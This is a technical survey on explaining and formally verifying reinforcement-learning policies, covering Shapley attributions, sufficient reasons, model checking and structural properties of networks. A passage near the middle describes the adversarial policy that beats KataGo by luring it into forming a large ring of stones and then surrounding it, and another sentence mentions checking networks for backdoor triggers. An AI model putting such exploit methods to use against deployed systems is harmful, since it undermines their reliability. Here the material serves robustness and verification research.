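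An input that matters can also get an attribution of zero. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, an agent that plays perfectly always draws, so its value function is zero in every position. All nine squares then get an attribution of zero, even if two of the opponent's marks are the only sign that the agent must block a line.

Beechey and colleagues explain outcomes by calculating what the agent would earn if it actually had to act with less information. In FastSVERL, a later version by two of the same researchers, the agent uses the averaged policy in the state being examined and its normal policy everywhere else. In the small grid, the averaged policy still goes north, so both coordinates correctly get zero.

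Using the averaged policy is itself an assumption. Beechey and colleagues prove that, among policies that use only the known features, it has the smallest mean squared difference from the original action probabilities. But if an agent passes obstacles on the left or the right depending on a hidden feature, its averaged policy picks a side at random. The attributions then explain how the agent differs from a random policy that it never follows.

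### Attributions for larger agents

Computing exact Shapley values requires $v(C)$ for every subset $C$ of the features, and each $v(C)$ is an average over states. With 20 binary features, there are $2^{20}$ subsets and up to $2^{20}$ states, so one explanation can require up to about a trillion terms.

FastSVERL, which Beechey and Şimşek (2025) introduce in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, trains two more networks to avoid this. The first receives states with some features masked and learns to predict the policy's action probabilities. It can't recover the masked features, so its squared error is smallest when it predicts the average of those probabilities over all states that match the visible features. This average is $v(C)$ with conditional filling-in. The second network learns to output the Shapley values of all features at once.

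Beechey and Şimşek tested this on versions of the code-breaking game Mastermind. In the smallest, with 8 features and 53 states, they could calculate the exact values, and the mean squared error of the estimates fell below 0.01. That is a good result, but a mean squared error of 0.01 still allows a typical error of up to 0.1. For action probabilities, an error that size could make attributions of 0.3 and 0.2 look equal.

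The largest version has 36 features and at least 280 billion states. Training the two networks took about 1.2 million and 0.7 million updates, hardly more than a version with 24 features needed. But nobody can calculate the exact values at this size, so the accuracy is unknown. Beechey and Şimşek point out that the training loss doesn't measure accuracy, because the second network learns to match the first one's approximations.

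They also give an example from this version, in which the agent has to find a four-letter code made of As, Bs and Cs. After guessing AACA, CCCC, CBCC and BCCC, it guessed CCCB. The attributions give most of the credit to guesses two to four. Beechey and Şimşek find this sensible because those guesses show that the code has one B and three Cs, and call the first guess redundant.

But the clue from the first guess isn't redundant. After guesses two to four, the code could still be CCBC or CCCB. The first clue showed that one letter was in the right place. That can only be the C in third position, so the code must be CCCB. Either the agent ignored this clue and guessed correctly by luck, or the neutral attributions are misleading. The researchers warn against reading too much into the example, but it shows how easily an attribution can seem to confirm a reasonable story when there are no exact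 values to compare it with.

Explanations also go out of date as an agent learns. In the small version of Mastermind, Beechey and Şimşek trained the explaining network alongside the agent. When they updated the explaining network only once or twice for each update of the agent, its errors rose sharply when the agent improved, but with ten or fifty updates the errors stayed fairly low.

### From attributions to a whole policy

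Some researchers have tried to use attributions to build a complete stand-in for a policy. A method called SILVER did this for tasks with two actions, and *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* extends it to tasks with more. The extended method computes Shapley values for many states and groups these values into as many clusters as there are actions. For each pair of clusters, it finds a point on the boundary between them, traces it back to a state, and labels that state with the original policy's action. It then fits a decision tree or a formula to the labeled states. The video game MsPacman has nine actions and therefore 36 pairs of clusters, so the stand-in for the whole policy is fitted to only 36 states.

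A state can be identified from its attributions only if no other state has the same ones. This condition fails even for the policy that copies the first of two features. With marginal filling-in, the states (1, 1) and (1, 0) both have attributions of 0.5 and 0.

*ReShap*, a later method by some of the same researchers, no longer selects states this way. It uses ordinary distillation on the states from 1,000 games, and the attributions serve only as commentary on the result. The stand-ins earned the following percentages of the original agents' reward (PPO and DQN are two training algorithms):

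| Game and algorithm | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| MsPacman, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |

With a third algorithm, the agents in MsPacman and RoadRunner always took the same action, so a tree with one leaf copied them perfectly. Linear regression does badly because it predicts an action's number and rounds it, as if action 7 were halfway between actions 6 and 8. One of the formulas for Shapley values in *ReShap* has a similar problem, since it averages the actions themselves. Beechey and colleagues had warned that this makes no sense for discrete actions and recommended averaging their probabilities instead.

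The trees learned from the actions, so their good results don't show that attributions together describe a policy. The attributions are also hard to interpret in the two Atari games, where the 16 features are unnamed numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen. For example, one path through the MsPacman tree leads to action 7 if feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. In LunarLander the features are physical quantities, and the lander's vertical speed has the largest attributions for all three algorithms. This is plausible for a task that depends on a soft landing, but a reader can't tell from the attributions at what speed the agent will fire its engine.

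### Whether local attributions add up

By the efficiency axiom, the attributions in a state add up to the policy's output there minus its average output, so anyone who knows the average can recover the output from the attributions. A list of attributions for every state would therefore be a complete explanation, but a very long one. For an agent with 20 binary features and two actions, the list would contain 20 numbers for each of the 1,048,576 states, while a table of the agent's actions needs only one bit per state.

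Averaging the attributions over all states makes the list shorter but removes most of the information. The averages for all features must add up to zero, because the attributions in each state add up to that state's output minus the average output, and these differences average to zero. For the policy that copies the first feature, that feature's marginal attribution is 0.5 in half of all states and −0.5 in the rest, so its average is zero even though it determines every action. *ReShap* averages absolute values instead, which shows how strongly a feature affects the output but not in which direction.

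A short explanation built from attributions would have to let readers infer what the agent does in many states from the attributions in a few. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this inference can fail even when the states are almost identical.

For example, suppose speed is the only input to the braking policies of three cars, and it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 km/h. At speed $u$, the first car brakes with probability $u/100$, the second with probability $1 - u/100$, and the third with probability 0.5. At 50 km/h, all three brake with probability 0.5, which is also each car's average over all speeds. Speed therefore gets an attribution of zero at 50 km/h in all three cars, although the probability of braking rises with speed in the first, falls in the second, and stays the same in the third.

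The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. One is completeness, which here means that the attributions add up to the output minus its average over a baseline distribution $\mu$:

$$\sum_j \Phi(f,\mu,x)_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)].$$

This is the efficiency axiom again and is unrelated to whether an explanation covers the whole policy. The other property is linearity. If $f$ is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's attribution must depend only on that feature's function, value and baseline. SHAP has both properties, according to Bilodeau and colleagues, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the effects of small changes along a path from a baseline input to the actual one.

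Suppose a user sees only the attributions and wants to know whether the output rises or falls when one feature changes slightly. The theorem shows that no rule for deciding is guaranteed to do better than random guessing. Two models can have exactly the same attributions even though the output rises in one and falls in the other, so any rule must answer "rises" with the same probability $p$ for both. The rule is then right about the first model with probability $p$ and about the second with probability $1-p$, and someone who ignores the attributions and answers "rises" with probability $p$ does just as well.

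The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline must sometimes take values outside the small range that the user asks about. Second, the possible models must include enough piecewise linear functions that a model can behave one way near the present input and another way further away. The distant behaviour can then cancel out the nearby behaviour's effect on the attributions. Reasonably large ReLU networks satisfy the second assumption. Linear models don't, and most attribution methods identify their behaviour correctly.

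A worst-case result leaves open whether attributions are useful for typical models. Bilodeau and colleagues find that complete and linear methods also fail on average for a class of polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. They cite a clinical-trial study in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the results. The example of the three cars shows why a value near zero doesn't imply that an input has no effect.

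The theorem doesn't cover conditional attributions for dependent features, because they aren't linear in this sense. For the policy that copies the first of two features, linearity would require the second to get zero, but conditional filling-in gives it 0.2. This does little to defend conditional attributions, because they equal marginal ones when features are independent, and the theorem applies there. The proof also leaves out binary features, although Bilodeau and colleagues say it would extend to features with more than a few distinct values.

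They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times on changed inputs. To find out whether a car brakes more at higher speeds around 50 km/h, one can run its policy at 45 and 55 km/h. The first car brakes with probability 0.45 at 45 km/h and 0.55 at 55 km/h, the second with 0.55 and 0.45, and the third with 0.5 at both speeds. Such tests cover only the inputs that someone tries, unlike a sufficient reason, which is a set of feature values that fixes the action for every combination of the other features.

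## Every input or only the inputs an agent can reach

Suppose a car has a camera and a radar, and its policy brakes exactly when both detect an obstacle. Let A mean that the camera detects an obstacle, and B that the radar does. When both are true, {A, B} is a sufficient reason for braking, because the car brakes whatever the values of its other features, but neither A nor B is sufficient alone.

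Now suppose that in every state the car can reach, the radar detects anything the camera detects. A then implies B in those states, so with the same policy, {A} is a sufficient reason if it only has to cover inputs the car can reach.

Much of the disagreement about short explanations is over which inputs they must hold for. Rao's theorem counts an error on any input, while the usual distillation methods fit a tree only to states that an agent has visited. The same question arises for attributions when choosing whether to fill in missing features from their marginal or conditional distribution.

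For a policy $\pi$, a state $s$ and a set of inputs $X$, the values that $s$ gives to a set of features $E$ are a sufficient reason if

$$\pi(x) = \pi(s) \quad \text{for every } x \in X \text{ with } x_i = s_i \text{ for all } i \in E.$$

*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) uses "sufficient reason" only for reasons with no superfluous features. Most work on neural networks calls such a reason minimal, meaning that dropping any one feature makes it insufficient. Removing inputs from $X$ leaves fewer conditions for a reason to meet, so the shortest reason can get shorter but never longer.

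Over all inputs, every sufficient reason under the parity policy contains all 20 features, because flipping any one of them changes the action. But if the agent can only reach inputs where the features form ten pairs and both features in a pair have the same value, the number of active features is always even. The agent then always takes the same action, so the empty set is a sufficient reason.

### Building a constraint into the reason

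Gorji and Rubin work out the general case for yes-or-no decisions in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021). Let $\varphi$ be the decision rule and $\kappa$ the constraint, with the decision undefined on inputs that violate $\kappa$. The sufficient reasons for a "yes" are exactly those of the rule $\kappa \to \varphi$, which gives "yes" on every excluded input. In the car example, this rule is $(A \to B) \to (A \wedge B)$, which simplifies to $A$. Existing software for finding reasons can therefore handle constraints when applied to $\kappa \to \varphi$.

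Assigning "no" to impossible inputs produces the longest reasons, because each reason then has to rule those inputs out as well.

In one test, Gorji and Rubin used records of 6,945 patients to build a decision tree that predicts recovery from a head injury. The tree's features include seven age groups, and every patient belongs to exactly one. For one patient, the path through the tree has five conditions. If the method ignores the constraint on age groups, it finds a reason with four conditions: the patient is not in age group 6, is not in age group 7, and has certain results on two medical examinations. If the method uses the constraint, it can replace both age conditions with "in age group 1", which leaves three conditions.

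The reason with four conditions is still valid, and it covers more patients because it applies to all of the first five age groups. In a complete explanation, this wider coverage may matter more than length, because fewer reasons are needed. Constraints can also increase the number of reasons. For one noughts-and-crosses board, Gorji and Rubin found 8 reasons without constraints and 46 after requiring that the players take turns.

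A shorter reason fails if the constraint it relies on fails. Suppose the car meets a block of foam that the camera detects and the radar misses. A holds, but the car doesn't brake. The rule that the car brakes whenever the camera detects an obstacle would be wrong, but {A, B} would still be a sufficient reason.

The constraint also has to be stated, and "A implies B" mentions two features, so it adds as much length to the explanation as it removes, unless the reader already knows it or it shortens many reasons at once. But a constraint this simple is easy to check while the car is driving. A one-line monitor could warn the driver whenever the camera detects an obstacle and the radar doesn't.

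### Freeing one feature at a time

A simple procedure uses a verifier to find a minimal sufficient reason for an action. It starts with every feature fixed at its present value, which is always a sufficient reason. It then frees one feature at a time, and the verifier checks whether any input that matches the remaining fixed values leads to a different action. If none does, the feature stays free. Otherwise, the procedure fixes it again. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir et al., 2023) extends this procedure to whole runs of an agent.

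In the car example, freeing A fails because the car doesn't brake when only the radar detects something. Freeing B also fails unless the query includes the constraint, which excludes inputs with A but without B. B can then stay free, which leaves {A} as the explanation.

This procedure takes $n$ checks for $n$ features, but its result depends on the order of the checks and may not be the smallest reason. Bassan and colleagues describe a network with three inputs, all equal to 1, where either the third input alone or the first two together fix the output. If the procedure frees the third input first, it returns the other two.

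To identify the smallest reason, the method finds sets of features that can change the action when they vary together. In the example, these are {1, 3} and {2, 3}. A sufficient reason must contain at least one feature from each set, since otherwise the whole set would be free to vary. The smallest reason is {3}, because feature 3 is in both sets.

Each check is computationally hard, because a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose the inputs are 0 or 1 and one condition of the puzzle is "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$". The expression

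$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - x_1 - (1 - x_2) - x_3\big)$$

equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A network can compute one such expression for each condition and take a certain action only if they all equal 1. To find out whether any input leads to that action, the verifier has to find out whether the puzzle has a solution. This problem is NP-complete, which means that a method that was always fast would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. (The proof needs some extra units if inputs can take any value between 0 and 1.)

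This is a worst case, and some networks are much easier to check, such as monotonic ones, in which raising an input never lowers the output. Experiments are needed to find out how long the checks take in practice.

### Reasons for a whole run

Bassan and colleagues tested their methods on two kinds of agent. One walks to a target on a 10-by-10 grid, using 8 features and a network with two layers of 8 units. The other steers a TurtleBot, a wheeled robot, using 9 features and two layers of 32 units. A reason for a run is a set of feature values, at one or more steps, that together force the agent to repeat all its actions.

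The rules of the environment constrain how one step can follow another. For example, the target on the grid never moves, so fixing its position at the first step fixes it for the rest of the run. One method explains each step separately, while another takes these rules into account. Both look for the smallest explanation, but only the second is guaranteed to find it for the whole run.

| Agent | Method | Average number of values | Average time | Runs completed |
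|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Each step separately | 35 | 4 s | 98.3% |
| Grid | With the rules | 7 | 39 s | 99.7% |
| TurtleBot | Each step separately | 17 | 77 s | 100% |
| TurtleBot | With the rules | 5 | 267 s | 96.8% |

On average, taking the rules into account made the reasons three to five times shorter. The averages leave out the few runs that hit the three-hour time limit per step. In one eight-step run on the grid, the agent observes 64 feature values, and five of them are enough to force all eight moves. These five are some of its position readings at the start and one sensor reading at the sixth step.

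The search setup also affected the results. When the researchers copied the network once for every step and checked the whole run in a single query, they found the smallest reason for fewer than a third of the runs. They also used SHAP and another attribution method to select the same number of features, but those features often failed to force the actions, especially in longer runs.

The reasons cover more than the reachable states, because a run may start from any state, including one where no real run would start. But the TurtleBot rules apply only to runs in which every step, except perhaps the last, is a left or right turn.

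In *Formal Explanations of Neural Network Policies for Planning*, Selvey, Grastien and Thiébaux (2023) look for facts about the starting state that determine a policy's whole sequence of actions. Their tasks involve no chance, so the starting state and the actions determine every later state. In one task, where a robot carries balls from one room to another, most explanations contained about a quarter of the facts in the input, namely the positions of the robot and the balls.

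The researchers obtained explanations for 93% of these problems, which had up to 15 balls, within four hours each. The problem with 14 balls took 41 actions and required 1,442 solver calls. In a task with up to ten blocks to stack, they could explain every successful plan within three hours. Ordinary networks were too large for the solver, so they had to train networks with most of the connections removed. They could use sliding puzzles only on a 2 by 2 grid.

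The solver works with rounded numbers, and the researchers left out ten problems where its errors were too large. The explanations are therefore less certain than a proof that an independent program can check.

Selvey and colleagues didn't use background knowledge about which states can occur, such as dependence between features. They expect that this knowledge could greatly simplify the explanations, but using it might make their faster algorithm return reasons that aren't minimal.

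### Larger networks and nearby inputs

An explanation can also cover only inputs close to the present one. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) does this for networks that classify images. Each reason is a set of pixels that determines the classification as long as the other pixels change by no more than a given amount.

To save time, the algorithm first merges units that behave alike, which gives a smaller network whose output is a range guaranteed to contain the original network's output. Any set of pixels that fixes the classification in the smaller network therefore fixes it in the original too. If a set doesn't fix it in the smaller network, the algorithm takes an input for which the range allows a different classification and runs it through the original. If the original still gives the same classification, the merging was too coarse, and the algorithm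 splits some of the merged units and tries again.

For handwritten digits, this reduced the average time per image from 208 to 122 seconds. For traffic signs, it took almost three hours instead of six and a half. With a limit of 100 seconds per digit, the reasons contained 204 of the 784 pixels on average, compared with 409 for the standard method. Two faster methods that rely on sampling produced truly sufficient sets for at most a quarter of the images.

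These reductions are large, but the tests didn't include policies, and the guarantee covers only a small region around one image. That region can contain images no camera would ever take, and it leaves out almost all the images a camera could take.

### Checking a policy state by state

If an agent can reach few enough states, a tool can run its policy on each one instead of analysing the network over all possible inputs. The verification tool COOL-MC starts at the initial state, runs the policy to get an action, adds every state that could follow, and repeats this until there are no new states. The result is a Markov chain, a list of states with the probabilities of moving between them, from which software can calculate the probability of any outcome of interest.

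*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies COOL-MC to a model of sepsis treatment based on about 17,000 patient records. The model has 717 states, most of which represent a cluster of similar patients. The policy observes 47 features and chooses one of 25 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. The policy's network has four layers of 512 units.

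The verified probability of survival is 0.8751, the highest any policy can achieve in this model; the lowest is 0.633. The high score is unsurprising because the agent began by imitating an optimal policy that the software had computed, and a safeguard replaced any worse action during further training. Facts about how the policy achieves this score are more informative. For example, the probability that a patient survives without ever receiving treatment is 21.6%.

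The policy can reach all 717 states, so restricting the analysis to reachable states excluded none. The restriction did reduce the number of possible transitions from 112,821 to 35,045, because the policy takes only one action in each state.

A complete explanation of the network can be much shorter if it covers only the states in the model. The network has roughly 825,000 parameters, or 13 million bits at sixteen bits each. A table giving one of 25 actions for each of the 717 states takes about 3,300 bits, and it is exact for a reader who has the list of states. However, the states are cluster averages, and a real patient's measurements would almost never match one exactly. When they don't, neither the table nor the verified probabilities apply.

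Gross also found that the policy relies mostly on how much fluid the patient received in the previous four hours. In 93.4% of states, scrambling this feature affected the policy's choices more than scrambling any other. Earlier doses correlate well with a patient's condition in the model, but that correlation may not hold in another hospital. The policy could then choose badly even though it achieves the optimal survival probability in the model.

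This finding depends on a different set of inputs from the verification. Scrambling one feature while leaving the others alone creates patients who don't exist in the model, much as marginal filling-in does. This helps predict what happens if the correlation breaks, but the resulting scores don't describe the 717 verified states.

### Proofs that use an explanation

Jason Gross and colleagues (2024) wrote proofs about small transformers that find the largest of four numbers. The proofs cover every possible input, but they guarantee only a minimum accuracy. The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies and compared each proof's length with how close its guarantee came to the true accuracy.

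Running every input through the network requires no understanding of how it works. The shorter proofs rely on an account of its algorithm, in which the network attends more to larger numbers and raises the score of whichever number it attends to. A proof can then check how strongly the network favors one number over another without checking every sequence that contains them. Shorter proofs generally required more understanding of this kind, and the guarantees were tighter when the account matched the network more closely.

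The first large reduction in length lowered the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points, but a further, much smaller reduction lowered it by another 25. The guarantee drops because the account only approximates the weights. The errors are small and have no apparent pattern, so the proof has to allow for them all combining in the worst possible way, and these worst cases add up across the parts of the network. ARC's heuristic explanations avoid this loss by giving up the guarantee.

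In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues used the approach to test explanations of networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 such rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. A proof based on their own explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, and it ran three times faster than trying every input. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from earlier researchers' explanations of the same kind of network. Those explanations left out too much to support a proof, though they may have been partly right.

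A threefold saving is modest, and none of these networks is an agent. The proofs also allow exceptions without identifying them, which is a serious weakness if someone can choose the inputs.

### Legal positions that ordinary play avoids

An opponent that chooses the inputs can defeat a policy that is otherwise very strong. KataGo, an open-source Go program, plays far better than any human in ordinary games. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program specifically to beat it. Their program won more than 97% of games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, although it loses to human amateurs.

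The adversarial policy wins by leading KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo doesn't respond to the danger until it is too late to save the stones. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat KataGo without help from a computer.

Every position in these games is legal, and KataGo reached all of them by following its own policy. They are rare in its training because it learned by playing against itself, and neither side played this way. The set of reachable states therefore depends on the opponent as well as the agent. The explanation "KataGo protects its large groups when they are in danger" could be accurate in almost all games between strong players and still fail against someone who knows this strategy.

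Adding the missing positions to the training gave only limited protection. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested three defences by training new attackers against each. The new attackers won 91% of games against a version of KataGo whose developers had added examples of the trap to its training, 81% against a version trained through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and 78% against a program with a different type of network, a vision transformer. Some of the defences stopped the original attack, but most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on it.

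A proof covering every legal position would rule out such surprises, but there are about $10^{170}$ legal positions, too many to check one by one as COOL-MC does with 717 states. There is also no obvious monitor like the one for the car, because nobody has a short rule that separates the positions KataGo handles well from those where it falls into the trap.

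## Structural properties that make a short, checkable account possible

An explanation that covers every input can be short if the policy has the right structure. The table gives the length of a complete explanation for several kinds of policy with 20 binary features and two actions, 0 and 1. The lengths leave out the few words needed to say which kind of policy it is.

| Structure of the policy | Length of a complete explanation |
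|---|---|
| None | about 1,048,576 bits for nearly all policies |
| The action depends on only 5 of the features | 46 bits |
| Each feature adds an amount to a score, and a high enough total gives action 1 | at most 400 bits |
| The action depends only on how many features are on | 21 bits |
| Turning a feature on never changes the action from 1 to 0 | about 184,700 bits or more for nearly all such policies |

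If only five of the 20 binary features matter, the table of actions shrinks from $2^{20}$ rows to $2^5 = 32$. Identifying which five takes another 14 bits, because there are 15,504 ways to choose them. For policies that choose an action by adding up a score, 400 bits are enough to specify any one of them, because there are fewer than $2^{400}$ such policies.

### A one-line statement with a long proof

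A short explanation can have a much longer proof. Suppose a ReLU network encodes a logic puzzle, like the one Wurm (2025) constructs in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, and the agent takes action 1 only on inputs that solve the puzzle. If the puzzle has no solution, "the agent always takes action 0" is a complete explanation.

The certificate has to show that the puzzle has no solution. A checker can try all of the roughly one million inputs when there are 20 variables, but with 300 variables there are more inputs than atoms in the observable universe. Unless NP = coNP, some unsolvable puzzles have no polynomial-length certificate in any format.

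This policy has every property in the table, since a constant action depends on no features. Having a simple structure therefore doesn't make a policy easy to check. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proves that checking whether a ReLU network's output ignores certain inputs is coNP-complete, as is checking whether the output never falls when an input rises. Some short claims are harder still, such as the claim that no trigger from a given set makes a network misbehave for every possible setting of the rest of the input. Under standard assumptions, even polynomially many ordinary robustness checks can't settle that claim in general.

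The proof that a network has a structural property is short when the property is visible in the weights. If every weight leading out of an input is zero, the network ignores that input, and anyone can confirm this by reading those weights. Developers can impose such properties by leaving inputs out, giving each feature its own small network, using the same weights in many places, forbidding negative weights, or limiting the number of memory states or non-zero weights. These restrictions don't guarantee that the policy will perform well. An ordinary network isn't guaranteed to acquire such a property in training, and if it does, developers still have to prove it.

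### Dependence on few features

If an agent is trained on only five of 20 binary features, running it on all 32 combinations of those five gives a complete table of its actions. If it is trained on all 20, that table is complete only if the other fifteen features are proven never to affect its actions.

Weak dependence on most features does not guarantee that a policy has a short, complete explanation. The sepsis policy relies mostly on a single feature, but features with little influence can still change its action in some states, so a complete explanation has to include them.

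A policy can also depend on only a few features in each state but on all of them across states. Suppose 16 of the 20 features are switches, and the other four give the number of one switch in binary. The agent takes action 1 if that switch is on. Five feature values then determine the action in any state, but every feature affects the action in some state, so a table needs all $2^{20}$ rows. A decision tree needs only 32 leaves, because it can test the four number features and then the switch they select. Short sufficient reasons for single decisions therefore don't show that the whole policy depends on few features, though they may suggest that a short tree exists.

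### Effects that add up

In an additive policy, each feature contributes to an action's score separately:

$$f(x) = b + \sum_i f_i(x_i).$$

If each of 20 features has ten possible values, 200 numbers and the constant $b$ describe the score completely, while a table of every possible input would need $10^{20}$ rows.

A neural additive model uses a separate small network for each feature's function $f_i$. If each network has one input and one hidden layer of 64 ReLU units, its graph has at most 65 straight pieces. For 20 features, a checker can go through all the pieces, of which there are at most 1,300, whereas an ordinary network with the same total of 1,280 units has up to $2^{1280}$ combinations of active and inactive units.

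In an additive policy, it is also easy to find the smallest sufficient reason for a decision by freeing features to vary in order, starting with the least influential. Suppose the score is 4 above the threshold, and changing each of four features could lower it by at most 4, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. A set of features is free to vary if its possible reductions add up to no more than 4. Freeing the features with reductions of 1 and 2 leaves two fixed. Freeing the feature with a reduction of 4 first means no others can be freed, which leaves a reason of three features. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) illustrates the same difference between a reason with no superfluous features and the smallest one.

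Restricting policies to an additive form can reduce performance. The linear policies of Mania and colleagues, which are the simplest additive policies, received less than half as much reward in HalfCheetah as the best neural method. Additive scores also can't represent some simple rules, such as braking when exactly one of two sensors detects an obstacle.

A network may instead divide a task among its internal units. In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) studied units in small robot policies and fitted a decision tree to each one to predict its value from the state of the environment. They scored how far each unit specialised in one path through the trees, with 1 as the ideal. Four common types of network scored between 0.91 and 0.94 on simple control tasks. But these scores were almost unrelated to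 the size of the explanations, with rank correlations between −0.11 and 0.16, so specialised units don't guarantee a short account.

### Symmetry and repeated weights

A policy is symmetric if some change to the state, such as a reflection, leaves the action the same or changes it in a matching way. Parity is an extreme case because reordering the features never changes the action, so a list of 21 counts can replace a million rows.

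Most symmetries save much less. A mirror symmetry can at best halve the table, and the eight rotations and reflections of a square grid can reduce it to about an eighth. Repeated weights can help more than these symmetries when they carry out the same step in many places. In the Sokoban network, one description of how a kernel extends a route covers every square on the grid. The repetition is also easy to certify, because the network stores these weights only once.

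A policy trained in a symmetric environment isn't necessarily symmetric. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Kekić, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent that swings a pendulum upright by applying torque. The task is the same in both directions, and the starting positions were evenly spread, yet the trained agent got more reward when it swung the pendulum clockwise. It would therefore have been wrong to describe the agent's behaviour on one side and assume the mirror image on the other.

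A developer can impose the symmetry afterwards. If $u(s)$ is the torque that a network chooses in state $s$, and $-s$ is the mirror image of that state, then

$$u_{\text{sym}}(s) = \tfrac12\big[u(s) - u(-s)\big]$$

reverses exactly when the state is mirrored. The proof takes one line and works for any network. The restriction can do harm, though. A pendulum hanging straight down at rest is its own mirror image, so the symmetric policy must apply zero torque there, and the pendulum never moves. An asymmetric policy can simply pick a side.

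### Monotonicity

Monotonicity, the last property in the table above, hardly shortens a complete explanation. Suppose an agent takes action 1 when more than ten of 20 features are on and action 0 when fewer than ten are. It can take either action in each of the 184,756 states with exactly ten features on and still be monotonic. There are therefore at least $2^{184{,}756}$ monotonic policies, and nearly all of them take about 184,756 bits or more to describe.

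Monotonicity makes single decisions much easier to check. To find out whether certain feature values force action 1, a checker sets all the other features to their lowest values and runs the policy once. If the action is still 1, no other combination can change it. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (2021) presents polynomial-time algorithms that find one explanation, meaning a set of feature values that forces the decision.

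The smallest explanation is harder to find, because freeing one feature at a time can end with a larger one. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) gives an example of this for a monotonic rule.

For general networks, *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) places the search for a smallest reason in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, because even checking a candidate is a coNP problem. *Cardinality-Minimal Explanations for Monotonic Neural Networks* (El Harzli, Cuenca Grau and Horrocks, 2022) proves that monotonicity lowers the complexity of this search to NP-complete for networks of on-off units.

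The proof uses a covering problem. Each input can be thought of as a security camera. Each hidden unit switches on if some active camera covers its room, and the output is 1 if every room is covered. When all the cameras are active, the smallest sufficient reason is the smallest set of cameras that covers every room. Finding such a set is known to be NP-hard.

El Harzli and colleagues also claim that a fast greedy method always finds the smallest reason if the units respond continuously and no weight is negative. This is false. Let the score be

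$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1) + 0.5c,$$

with action 1 if it is at least 0.9, and let all three features equal 1. Then $a$ and $b$ are enough, because they keep the score at 1 or more. But the greedy method begins with all features at zero and ranks them by how much each raises the score on its own. It picks $c$ first, then still needs both $a$ and $b$, and returns all three. Steep continuous units can also imitate the on-off units in the camera example, so a fast method that always worked would prove that P = NP.

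Monotonicity is easy to impose. El Harzli and colleagues set every negative weight to zero after each training step, which makes the network monotonic and lets anyone confirm it by checking the signs of the weights. Their network predicted loan defaults with 60% accuracy, compared with 65.2% for the best published method, and responses to blog posts with an error of 0.175, compared with 0.158. They expected some loss of accuracy because, in both tasks, only some features have effects that always go in one direction.

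The sufficient reasons for the loan predictions contained 27.6 of the 28 features on average. The greedy method may have missed shorter ones, so this figure is only an upper limit on the average length of the shortest sufficient reasons. But the result shows that an explanation can be quick to find and check and still be nearly as long as the input.

### Few memory states

A policy with memory can respond to everything the agent has seen so far. If there are four possible observations per step, a run of 100 steps has $4^{100}$ possible histories, or about $10^{60}$. A finite-state machine with ten memory states covers them all with a 40-line table. Each line lists the action and the next memory state for one combination of memory state and observation.

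Koul and colleagues developed a method for extracting finite-state machines from recurrent networks, which carry stored numbers from one step to the next. As Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) describe it in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, additional networks learn to compress the observations and the stored numbers into simpler codes from which they can reconstruct the originals. The method then builds the machine from these codes. The machine can show, for example, that a policy goes through a repeating cycle, but Sequeira and Gervasio point out that the codes are hard to interpret.

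A certificate for such a machine can cover runs of any length. Suppose each memory state stands for a region of possible stored numbers. For each of the 40 lines, a verifier must prove that the network takes the stated action everywhere in the region and moves to the region for the next state. If the agent starts in the region for the initial state, these 40 proofs cover every later step. Each proof may still be hard, but the verifier doesn't have to check $10^{60}$ histories.

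Every network that runs on a computer has finite memory, but one that stores 32 sixteen-bit numbers could still have $2^{512}$ memory states. A short account requires a small number of states, which developers can guarantee by allowing only a few codes during training. Otherwise, a short account is possible only if many of the network's memory states are interchangeable.

### Sparse weights

In a weight-sparse network, most weights are exactly zero. Suppose a network has a billion weights of sixteen bits each, of which a million are non-zero. Listing the positions of the non-zero weights takes about 11 million bits and listing their values takes 16 million, compared with 16 billion bits for listing every weight. But an ordinary network with only a million weights takes 16 million bits, so the sparse one is worth its extra length only if it performs better or is easier to understand.

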